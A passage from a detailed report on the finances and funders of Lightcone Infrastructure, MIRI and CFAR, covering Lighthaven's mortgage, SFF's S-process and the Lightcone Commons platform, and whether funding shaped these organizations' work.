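| Mortgage interest for the year | $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Income from clients | $1.8m | $2.6m | $3.2m |
| Shortfall | $0.8m | none | $0.4m |

About $300,000 of the 2025 cost was property tax. Lightcone had applied for an exemption, and if the authorities grant it and refund the tax, the campus will have come close to breaking even.

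Donors also had to cover $1.7 million for LessWrong and the other projects, and the $1 million in delayed interest. With the campus's $400,000 shortfall, the total came to $3.1 million, almost exactly what donors gave that year, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. Without the delayed interest, the gap would have been $2.1 million, and Open Philanthropy's old grant for LessWrong would have covered about three-fifths of it.

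The campus also depended heavily on one client, MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS rented space for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, or 38% of client income, but it was moving to its own building. Habryka thought the move might raise income in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client. But finding replacements would take time, and he expected income to grow by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026.

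### The appeal for 2026

In December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month of funding left and asked for money again. It needed about $2 million to continue as before and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven. He would find somewhere to keep LessWrong's content but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget.

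If it raised exactly $1.4 million, Lightcone would survive by mortgaging the neighboring building. He estimated that this would add about $70,000 a year in interest and reduce the campus's income by another $30,000 to $50,000.

By June 2026, donors had given $1,457,155 on the page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, about $57,000 above the closure threshold. The full total was probably higher, because that figure excludes the wire transfers and large cryptocurrency gifts that Lightcone took directly. Lightcone stayed open and launched its new platform for donors that year. Its last two appeals began in late November and mid-December, so one for 2027 would normally come around the end of 2026.

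### The projects Lightcone dropped or postponed

The loss of funding did the most damage to work on better ways to distribute donors' money. Lightcone had already stopped running Lightspeed Grants, and in 2025 it did less work on grantmaking software, largely because nobody was paying for it.

Habryka had also wanted to build a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that closed in 2024. FTX's lawsuit had made Lightcone a poor place to host a new institute. In late 2024 he still listed the idea among things he lacked the time and money to do, but the next year's appeal did not include it.

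In late 2024 the team spent about two months testing AI writing and research tools for LessWrong. It stopped because Habryka thought anything they built would be out of date within a year, not because of money.

Visits to LessWrong and page views rose by about 65% in 2025, though Habryka suspected that visits by AI agents had roughly doubled the apparent increase. His team also built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI, and charged about $100,000, less than the work cost in salaries.

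### The case for replacing the lost money

In a comment on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 fundraising appeal, Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy wrote that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best donation options. Rose thought LessWrong was the main public place for detailed discussion of AI safety research and had noticed more links to it in mainstream news.

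Many of the other people praising Lightcone were users who felt they owed it something. Rose reported not feeling this way, and historically feeling less in tune with Lightcone than those users did. That makes the endorsement more useful to an outsider, though Rose had worked on several of the earlier grants and so was partly defending past decisions. Rose endorsed only LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects.

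The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Lightcone his top choice among the charities he had reviewed. He wrote that losing LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or Lighthaven would be "a major, quite bad unforced error". He thought that with more money, Lightcone could pay off its mortgage and buy the surrounding buildings, partly to protect itself from neighbors who might cause trouble.

Mowshowitz disclosed that he sits on CFAR's board, publishes on LessWrong and has known everyone involved for a long time. He has also served three times as an SFF evaluator. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025), he wrote that he had too little time to investigate every promising applicant seriously and relied heavily on rules of thumb. In SFF's 2025 round, he gave low priority to projects that mainly support other people's work. Lightcone is largely that kind of project, so his enthusiasm for it could mean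 that the case was exceptionally strong, or that knowing the people influenced his judgment.

One donor gave Lightcone $3,000 but thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid major cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Mowshowitz opposes this way of thinking in general. He argues that if donors give only when a charity's most important work is in danger, they reward charities for putting that work at risk and punish those that protect it.

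Another evaluator preferred AI policy and explained why with a hypothetical example. In the example, there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point per donation, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better. A donation to Lightcone is then worth two points, twice as much as one to an average safety group. But if good policy work is worth five points, the donor should still fund policy. The conclusion depends entirely on the five-point figure, which the evaluator offered only as an illustration.

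Others wanted to pay for only part of Lightcone. One critic would have recommended Lighthaven but doubted that LessWrong was better than a collection of independent blogs. He thought much of the site's growth came from writers who would otherwise have published elsewhere, and that its voting system encouraged groupthink. A donor who agreed with him could not easily fund only Lighthaven, because Lightcone raised money for all its projects together.

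### Mikhail Samin's case against donating

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, argued against giving Lightcone anything. Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted his summary in its appeal, among the endorsements.

Samin's most easily tested complaint, that running LessWrong costs far less than Lightcone spends, is correct on Lightcone's own figures. Habryka expected about 65% of the core staff's time in 2025 to go to LessWrong. That share of the $1.4 million staff budget, plus $120,000 for hosting and software, comes to about $1 million, less than a quarter of the total budget.

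But clients were paying for most of the campus, which was the largest part of that budget. LessWrong accounted for more than half of the $1.9 million that Lightcone needed from donors in a normal year.

Samin may also think that LessWrong could cost less. Habryka would answer that the site needs constant work. The number of new posts more than tripled in 2025, many of them AI-generated and against the site's rules, and his staff built new tools to sort through them. But they also spent about eight months of staff time rebuilding the site's code, which was a controversial choice within the team.

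Samin also objected to how Lightcone used its resources. He wrote that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke, and he accused Lightcone of helping people whose work could destroy the world. Moskovitz had also complained about speakers, though different ones. Both men thought that a donor shares responsibility for who speaks at the events it helps fund.

Lightcone said in its booking announcement that it offers discounts to projects it approves of and rents to a wide variety of others to cover its costs. Losing donors makes that policy harder to change, because if Lightcone turns away a client who pays $100,000, it has to raise another $100,000 in donations.

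Samin also wrote that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals and that some donors, whom his summary does not name, regret having given. But another person, who gave $10,000, thought Lightcone's standards of honesty and integrity might be the highest in the field. Outsiders have little way to tell which account is right.

### CFAR had little left to lose

By June 2024 CFAR had long since lost its general support and largely stopped teaching, so Good Ventures' withdrawal did not interrupt a full program. CFAR's workshops resumed more than a year later.

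Open Philanthropy's two-year, $700,000 grant for the summer program SPARC ran out within months of the announcement. If the new exclusions prevented a renewal, SPARC lost about $350,000 a year.

CFAR also lost Lightcone, which was still legally a CFAR project in mid-2023 but was a registered charity of its own by its appeal in late 2024. After the split, CFAR's reported revenue no longer included Lightcone's donations and campus income, so a drop in that revenue is weak evidence about CFAR's own finances. The two are still not completely separate, and Mowshowitz described "some lingering ties".

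### MIRI's reserves

MIRI's last known general support grant from Open Philanthropy came in 2020. Good Ventures therefore had no such grant to withdraw in 2024, though MIRI may have lost the chance of a future one.

MIRI had planned a formal fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but canceled it because it didn't urgently need the money. It expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). It had spent less than planned, about $5.6 million, and its investments in stocks and bonds had done well. It had also hired new teams and moved to a larger office.

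A year later MIRI expected to have $10 million left. Its 2026 budget was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for public outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for operations. Two years at that rate would cost $16 million, so MIRI set out to raise the other $6 million. Its bestselling book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

About 350 people gave MIRI $1.8 million, and SFF matched $1.6 million of it. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the goal but the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. Nearly a third of the individual donations arrived on 31 December. More than half of the donors were new, although returning donors gave 62% of the money. The new donors eased MIRI's worry that its change of strategy had left it without supporters.

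In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal. Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). His gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had recommended for MIRI, and about two-thirds of all Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI since 2016. MIRI credited Moskovitz himself, not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so the gift does not show that Good Ventures had changed its rules.

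These donations raised MIRI's reserves from $10 million to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at its planned budget.

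## Who pays now and how the new funders decide

Lightcone now depends on Jaan Tallinn's grants, gifts from other individuals and rent from Lighthaven's clients. MIRI relies on its reserves and on the large donors who replenished them. These sources differ greatly in the kind of control they have. Lighthaven's mortgage lender has the strongest control because the lender could foreclose on the campus.

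### The debt on Lighthaven

Lightcone paid $16.5 million for the property and about $6 million to renovate it, and it owes $1 million a year in mortgage interest. That would be 5% on a $20 million loan or 8% on a $12.5 million one. Habryka thought the renovation had added only about half its cost to the property's value, which would make the campus worth around $19.5 million. At that price, Lightcone would get nothing from a sale after repaying the larger loan, but about $7 million after repaying the smaller one.

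If a borrower stops paying a mortgage in California, the lender can usually sell the pledged property without suing. It can record a notice of default, wait about three months, announce a sale and auction the property a few weeks later. The lender takes what it is owed from the proceeds, and the owner keeps anything left over. Lightcone could stop the process by catching up on its payments, but it would have to find the cash within months.

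A lender can also choose to wait, as Lighthaven's did when it agreed to postpone the interest due in November 2024.

### How the S-process works

SFF distributes Tallinn's money through a procedure called the S-process, short for "simulation process". It first filters applicants through speculation grants, which are small early awards from individuals with budgets for making them. Applicants who get one are guaranteed consideration in the main round.

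Each evaluator then draws a curve for each applicant they assess, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The first $100,000 might keep a group running, while the fifth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office. Evaluators discuss and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money to entrust to each one before another evaluator's next choice looks better.

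Finally, the software allots the money in turns. At each turn, one participant's next dollars go to whatever that participant values most, given what every applicant has already received.

Suppose two funders, Ada and Ben, have $300,000 each and follow one evaluator apiece. Three applicants want money, and the software hands it out in steps of $100,000. The table shows the value each evaluator puts on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

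| Applicant | Ada's evaluator | Ben's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 10, 7, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Lab | 8, 4, 1 | 9, 6, 2 |
| School | 2, 1, 0 | 7, 5, 3 |

Ada goes first and funds the forum, a payment she values at 10. Ben funds the lab (9). Ada then funds the forum again (7), and Ben chooses the school (7) over a second payment to the lab (6). Ada uses her last $100,000 for the lab's second payment (4), and Ben gives his to the school (5). Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

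If Ada and Ben had given separately, without knowing each other's plans, both would have paid for the lab's early needs, and the lab would have received $300,000 and the school $100,000. Taking turns moved $100,000 from the lab's third payment, which was worth 1 to Ada and 2 to Ben, to the school's second payment, which Ben valued at 5.

The result depends partly on who goes first. If Ben had gone first, the forum would have received $300,000 and the school $100,000, though smaller steps reduce this effect. Participants can also misstate their values to make others pay for projects they all like. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as an SFF evaluator four times, argues in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can play honestly and do well, because the others would easily notice anyone gaming the system.

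### Twelve judges and one funder

The forum did well in this example even though Ben's evaluator thought it worthless. An applicant needs only one evaluator who values it highly and has money to allot, because nobody else can vote it down. A single funder could get the same result. If Ada had all $600,000 and entrusted half to each evaluator, every applicant would still receive $200,000.

The grants to Lightcone and MIRI show how much this can matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round had twelve evaluators, six in a Main track and three each in tracks concerned with freedom and fairness. The figures below come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

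| Recommended by | Lightcone | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $1,245,000 | $46,000 |
| Freedom track | $26,000 | $1,561,000 |
| Fairness track | $0 | $0 |
| Simulated average of all evaluators | $40,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1,311,000** | **$1,607,000** |

The Main track accounted for 95% of Lightcone's recommended funding, and the Freedom track for 97% of MIRI's. If SFF had used only one of these tracks, one of the two organizations might have received almost nothing. MIRI's low figure in the Main track probably reflects recusals rather than a low opinion of its work. Two of the track's six evaluators were MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and SFF's recusal rules would have barred them from evaluating it.

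Lightcone would receive about $655,000 of the $1,311,000 as new money, at the half rate Tallinn set after helping with the FTX settlement. The rest would cancel about half of the $1.29 million he planned to withhold. That makes Tallinn a creditor of sorts, but a much weaker one than the mortgage lender, because if Lightcone closed, he would have no future grants from which to recover the money.

SFF also recommended about $1.2 million for four other projects that named Lightcone as the charity receiving their grants, including John Wentworth's and David Lorell's research. Counting that money as Lightcone's own would nearly double its apparent support from SFF.

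Tallinn was the sole funder of this round, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in total, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected. He was also the funder of the previous round, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). SFF again names him as the funder for 2026 and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million.

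Under the S-process, applicants can still lose funding if Tallinn changes his mind. He decides how much money to entrust to each evaluator, and in 2025 he could adjust the final amounts. In the example, if Ada entrusted the whole $600,000 to the evaluator who sees no value in the forum, the lab and the school would get $300,000 each and the forum would get nothing. If she stopped giving, all three would get nothing, even if many evaluators rated them highly.

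So far Tallinn has used this power very differently from Good Ventures. He recruits evaluators who disagree with one another and gives them a lot of freedom, which has led to grants for longevity research and for a campaign to give rivers legal rights, as Habryka noted in *Lightcone Commons*. Tallinn seems willing to fund choices he would not have made himself, but his evaluators cannot require him to keep doing so.

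The evaluators are also short of time. In SFF's 2026 round, SFF asked them to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications that had already passed the first filter, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz consistently worked more than the expected hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was breaking down. With so little time, evaluators may rely on what they already know about an applicant, which would favor established organizations such as MIRI and Lightcone over newcomers.

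### Matching offers

In 2025 SFF began making some of its grants as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other people donate too. Applicants who accepted a matching pledge got a boost in the calculation, because the software counted the outside donations as part of the grant's effect. SFF wanted to bring in more donors and make its grantees less dependent on its funding.

MIRI took $1,392,000 of its recommendation in this form, and Lightcone took $500,000. SFF matched gifts to MIRI dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million. The match in Lightcone's appeal for 2026 was much less generous, at 12.5 cents per dollar, or $325,000 if Lightcone raised $2.6 million.

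A generous match makes one source of income depend on another. If a donor withholds $1,000 from MIRI while the match is running, MIRI may lose $2,000, whereas Lightcone would lose $1,125. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was similar because it depended on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere. Both arrangements encourage an organization to find more supporters, but they also increase its losses when other donations fall.

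Matching may not attract much new money either. One person whose organization had received an SFF matching pledge commented under Habryka's launch post that many matched donations would have happened anyway. MIRI's influx of new donors coincided with both its match and its bestselling book, so it can't be attributed to the match alone.

### Individual donors and paying customers

Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, could decide without a committee. Each gift would cover a little over six months of the $1.9 million gap that Lightcone later expected in a normal year. A recipient can't plan around such gifts, but it doesn't have to write a renewal report or satisfy a program officer.

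Small donors have the least influence individually. MIRI's roughly 350 donors in 2025 gave an average of about $5,100, and it would take more than 1,900 donors giving that amount to match Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million. MIRI could lose one of them over a disagreement without having to change anything. Small donors would have power only if many left at once, perhaps because of a scandal or a change of strategy.

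Lighthaven's customers pay for a service and need not approve of LessWrong. In October 2025 Lightcone built a website in a week for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. Its authors later asked Lightcone to print a disclaimer saying that they had hired it only because it could build the site quickly, and that they did not endorse its other work or its philosophy. A customer can separate itself from Lightcone's other work with a two-sentence disclaimer, whereas Moskovitz had felt that he could not separate himself from what his grantees did.

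Lightcone still shares some of the campus's value with organizations it knows well. It asks the client to name the most it would pay, estimates its own cost of hosting the event, and charges the midpoint. A group willing to pay $100,000 for an event that costs Lightcone $40,000 would pay $70,000. The method relies on trust, because the same group could pay only $60,000 by claiming a limit of $80,000.

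Some of this income comes indirectly from the same donors. In 2025, SFF recommended $289,000 for MATS, the campus's largest client that year. If Tallinn stopped giving, Lightcone could lose his grants, and some of its customers could have less to spend.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, the platform that Habryka launched in July 2026, opens the S-process to more funders. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year may join. Funders can read the applications and most of the evaluations before committing anything. They can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose projects directly. Habryka plans a round every three months.

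Funders who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose one funder has $1 million and another has $3 million. Both want the project to get at least $100,000, but only the larger funder wants it to get $150,000. The smaller funder pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the larger pays $75,000. The larger funder also pays the remaining $50,000, for a total of $125,000.

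Once all the funders have approved their own final lists, each must pay within two months or be barred from future rounds. No funder can block another's grant, which protects unpopular projects but can't fully separate the funders' money. If two funders with equal budgets share a $100,000 project that either would have funded alone, each saves $50,000, which one of them might spend on something the other detests.

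The platform also addresses Moskovitz's complaint that he lacked the time to judge organizations himself. Habryka estimates that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in as little as two or three hours. He suggests allowing about 10 hours for a funder who first has to get to know the evaluators, and about 50 for one who chooses projects directly.

His tentative list of funders for the first round was:

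| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3 million and $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund, which works on AI risk | about $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | about $300,000 together |

These amounts add up to about $24.3 million, of which Tallinn and Moskovitz would supply 62%. Tallinn's condition made the round more fragile than the number of funders suggests. Without Moskovitz, the funders other than Tallinn would have given about $9.3 million, slightly less than Tallinn required, so Moskovitz's withdrawal could have cost the round $15 million unless someone made up the difference.

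Lightcone Commons now reports that the round's grants have been decided. Other programs have also begun to use the platform. The Epistemics Fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, takes applications through it, and each application also enters the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

### Lightcone as both fundraiser and referee

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators they follow, with discounts for large sums. Lightcone would receive up to $600,000 from a $20 million round. Four such rounds a year would bring in up to $2.4 million, more than the roughly $2 million in donations it needed for 2026. Lightcone would keep less than that after the discounts and the cost of running the platform, but this could become the first project it runs for other donors that pays for itself.

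It also puts Lightcone in an awkward position. Lightcone had stayed out of Lightspeed Grants for this reason, but under the new platform's launch rules, evaluators may recommend any organization, including Lightcone. Lightcone's staff also give every application an initial rating before the evaluators read it, and one commenter asked whether those ratings would steer money according to the staff's tastes.

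Habryka also chooses most of the evaluators. The first seven he announced included himself, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Mowshowitz, who sits on CFAR's board. Four of the seven therefore have formal ties to the three organizations that lost or outgrew Open Philanthropy's support. SFF's strict recusals had cost Lightcone money. A looser system could correct that, but would also make it easier for friends to fund one another.

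The LTFF contributed money, and Habryka and another of its managers planned to serve as evaluators. Lightcone waived both fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the waiver but said fees were the smaller issue, since personal ties can also affect who gets grants.

Funders have some protection because they can see most evaluations, ignore Habryka's choices and take their money elsewhere before the round closes. Applicants have less protection, and a group that has quarreled with Lightcone may worry about sending its plans to Lightcone's staff. That worry will grow if more funders give through the same platform.

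### Money from AI companies

Mowshowitz thinks a platform like this is urgent because employees and investors at Anthropic and OpenAI will soon have far more money to give away. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Semafor that he expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). He assumed that both companies would go public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had done so by late November 2026.

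Lightcone's yearly need for donations is about 1/20,000 of Berger's figure, so even a tiny share of that money would make Good Ventures' departure financially irrelevant. Lightcone is already preparing for the money. Together with the crowdfunding site Manifund, it runs a 12-week program for new companies. Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure (2026) tell founders that "vast torrents" of philanthropic funding will come from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation.

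So far, no large donation to the three organizations has been publicly credited to a current employee of either company. Some of these employees could be among the anonymous donors, such as the one who gave MIRI $2.9 million in January 2026 or the two who joined the first round of Lightcone Commons.

Tallinn, however, has been funding these groups all along. He led an early investment round in Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). Liron Shapira, an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round, found a "delicious irony" in using this wealth to reduce the danger from AI. Tallinn's priorities for that round included speed limits on training AI and a global off switch, which could lower the value of his shares. His support for MIRI, which wants to stop the race altogether, also suggests that he doesn't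 fund only groups that are friendly to Anthropic. Newer shareholders who work at Anthropic may be less willing to fund people who want to shut it down.

Mowshowitz expects wise new donors to fear that once they start giving money away, they will no longer be able to have normal friendships and conversations, because everyone around them may want a grant. He sees the same risk for evaluators, including himself, although he says it has not happened to him at SFF.

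Chen, who works with Habryka on the program for new companies, asks what would happen if the value of the leading AI companies fell by 80% within two years. One person he consulted cited an AI model's 10% estimate of the chance of this, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. If so, Lightcone and MIRI could have several large donors and still lose much of their funding at once, as Lightcone did when FTX collapsed. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be less urgently needed if AI had stalled. Even then, Lightcone would still owe $1 million in interest every year.

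## Whether the funding changed what the organizations worked on and said

Open Philanthropy's money had more effect on which projects its grantees could afford than on what they believed. MIRI continued research that Open Philanthropy had criticized in writing, and the grants it received grew. Lightcone stopped work on its grantmaking program largely because Open Philanthropy stopped paying for it. It is much harder to tell what people at these organizations kept to themselves because they needed the money.

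### How a funder can shape other people's work

A funder can shift a field toward one approach without changing anyone's views. Suppose ten research groups of equal size work on AI safety, five using one approach and five using another. If a funder doubles the size of the first five, their approach grows from half of the field's work to two-thirds.

Funders can also pay for one of an organization's projects and refuse the rest, as Open Philanthropy did with Lightcone in 2023, or pay to move people from one kind of work to another. If a funder's rules are vague, applicants may drop whatever they guess it would dislike. Grant records don't show those guesses because they list only what a funder paid for.

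### Resource dependence theory

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out a theory of this kind of power in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organization's environment consists of other organizations with their own interests, any of which can constrain it by controlling something it needs. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) traces the idea to an earlier account by the sociologist Richard Emerson, in which A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere.

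The theory predicts that a charity with one dominant funder will give in to some of the funder's demands while its leaders try to make it less dependent. Davis and Cobb rank the ways of reducing dependence by how much freedom an organization loses. It loses little by finding other suppliers, more by giving the powerful organization a seat on its board in exchange for support, and the most by merging with it.

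Grantees can also have power over their funder. Open Philanthropy needed organizations like MIRI because it had spending targets to meet and few groups worked on AI risk in 2016.

One serious objection to resource dependence theory is that scholars cite it far more than they use it. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011. The vast majority mentioned the book only as a passing reference to power or resources, and Pfeffer had complained that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. Researchers have largely confirmed some of its specific predictions, but mostly those about how companies merge, form alliances and choose directors.

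Even some of the original evidence was questionable. Pfeffer and Salancik reported a pattern in how often competing companies shared directors, although American law had banned the practice since 1914. Davis and Cobb explain that the data probably grouped very different businesses into one industry, so a paint maker and a drug company counted as competitors.

The theory is also too flexible unless it includes advance predictions of who will yield and when, because it can explain a grantee's obedience as dependence and its resistance as a strategy for staying independent. Judging by revenue share, MIRI should have been easiest to influence in 2019 and 2020, when Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of its income and the large cryptocurrency gifts had not yet arrived. Lightcone should have been easiest to influence in 2023 and 2024.

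### Movement capture and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis uses "movement capture" to describe how private funders use their money to influence the decisions of civil rights organizations. She expects funders to have the most influence when an organization is young and has few other donors, or when it is in financial trouble.

Her example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American civil rights organization founded in 1909. In its early decades, its priority was fighting lynching and mob violence. It was poor, and no donor had given it as much as $1,000 before the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation set up in 1922.

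In 1929 a committee of the Fund proposed a campaign for equal rights in schools, voting, railroads and juries. It set aside $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item in the budget. The next year the committee cut the plan to $100,000 and dropped the work on lynching.

Francis uses letters to argue that the NAACP went along reluctantly. Walter White, one of its leaders, was slow to send the Fund's negotiator a revised plan and complained that he didn't understand what the negotiator wanted. He finally sent a draft that followed the negotiator's suggestions, adding that he had "no pride of authorship". The Great Depression then shrank the Fund, and the campaign narrowed to education. It ended in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

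The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes who influenced whom, arguing that the NAACP's leaders subtly turned the Garland Fund's money toward plans they already had. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst 2020) summarizes his exchange with Francis. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt 2022) points out that the Fund's first grant to the NAACP paid for a newspaper campaign against lynching. James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader, sat on the Fund's board and wrote the 1929 proposal with two others. Many of the other directors distrusted courts, so it would have been odd for them to force a campaign of lawsuits on the NAACP.

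Francis thinks calling the change strategic ignores the position of black leaders who had to ask white funders for money. This part of her argument doesn't apply well to Open Philanthropy, whose staff often had social ties to the people they funded.

Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, is no longer very interested in who captured whom. He now describes "mutual remaking", in which the Fund brought labor and civil rights groups into contact and all of them changed. Something similar happened with MIRI, which had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to take up AI risk before receiving any of its money. When the two later agreed, it may have been because Open Philanthropy had changed its views.

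The best evidence of capture would be a change that came after the funding, brought the organization closer to the funder's views, and went against what its own leaders had wanted.

### Whether more sources of income help

Resource dependence theory implies that a charity with several sources of income is freer. Researchers have mostly studied whether such a charity is financially safer, and their findings are mixed.

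Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* sets out the usual argument for varied funding, which is that a charity with two sources can survive losing one. The counterargument is that a new source can bring new risks. Investment theory suggests that varied funding makes income steadier but lower on average, and *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* warns charities not to take this trade-off for granted. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* reports that more varied income harmed the finances of the 11,335 such organizations it covers between 2003 and 2020.

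Many charities don't diversify their funding much. *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of American nonprofits get most of their revenue from a single category, such as government or individual gifts. Bridgespan (2025) reports that about 90% of large nonprofits grew by concentrating on one main source. Bridgespan studied only organizations that had already become large, so its findings can't show how many others tried the same approach and failed.

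Relying on one category of funding is also different from relying on one funder. A charity funded by 10,000 small donations relies on one category, but no single donor can tell it what to do.

Lightcone's experience shows how new income can add risk, since Lighthaven's rent came with a mortgage and FTX's grants led to a lawsuit.

These studies measure financial health, but a charity could be financially stable because it does whatever its funder wants. MIRI became more independent in 2021 because of two cryptocurrency gifts, not a broad base of donors. Savings may protect an organization's freedom better than having many donors who could all leave.

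### MIRI's changes of direction

After its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy hoped that MIRI's newer machine learning program would prove more valuable than its theoretical research, called Agent Foundations. MIRI did little with the newer program, and by 2017 two of the researchers behind it were leaving. Open Philanthropy increased MIRI's funding even though MIRI kept working on Agent Foundations.

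MIRI later changed direction three times.

| Date announced | Change | MIRI's main reasons | Open Philanthropy's share of revenue that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Keep most new research private | Results might help others build dangerous AI; researchers could think more freely | 22% |
| December 2020 | Move away from the research directions begun in 2017 | Its leaders no longer had enough hope in them | 66% |
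| January 2024 | Put policy and public communication ahead of research | Research was unlikely to succeed in time; the public had become more willing to listen | None |

In 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, announced that the organization would keep its results private unless it decided to release them. He wanted his researchers to follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to share, and to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders. This decision is the most useful test of whether the funding changed what MIRI did, because Open Philanthropy had judged MIRI largely by its papers, and a grantee trying to please it would have published more of them.

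Three months later, the committee that set the size of Open Philanthropy's grants voted to give MIRI more money even though MIRI was publishing less, and MIRI's 2020 grant was larger still. The committee's members may have known more about MIRI's private work than the public did.

In late 2020, when MIRI depended on Open Philanthropy more than ever, it admitted that its newer research had largely failed. An organization worried about its next grant might have played down the failure, but MIRI had received $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy only eight months earlier and had some time before it would need to ask again.

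MIRI turned to public campaigning nearly two years after its last grant ran out and five months before Good Ventures' withdrawal, so neither the grants nor the withdrawal can have directly caused the change. MIRI also parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in 2024. It had kept the program for eight years after Open Philanthropy criticized the work, and ended it when no Open Philanthropy funding was at stake.

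The money may still have affected MIRI's tone. Open Philanthropy had complained in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic communication put off mainstream researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky published two of his bleakest essays about humanity's chances in April and June 2022, just as the last grant was ending. Resource dependence theory would predict that timing. But MIRI's research had recently failed and AI was advancing quickly, which would have made him gloomier regardless of MIRI's funding.

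### The advisers' doubts, ten years later

In 2016 the advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called AI transformative if it brought about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Half of that time has now passed. All the leading AI systems use deep learning, and a transformation before 2036 looks much more likely than it did to most people in 2016. In March 2024, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that rapid progress had led him to expect more transformative results from AI.

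The advisers' doubts have held up well. No leading AI company is known to rely on Agent Foundations to keep its systems safe, and MIRI itself has concluded that technical research probably won't be ready in time.

Pushing MIRI into machine learning might still have been a mistake. MIRI now thinks alignment research as a whole is too slow, including the work the advisers preferred. Open Philanthropy had also valued MIRI's pessimism about standard methods, and would have lost some of that by making MIRI more like other organizations.

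### The $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory less than two years old. The grant came to $10 million a year, eight times the annual amount MIRI began receiving that October. In total, Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in general support for MIRI, CFAR, LessWrong and Lightcone.

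OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a much closer partnership. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership.

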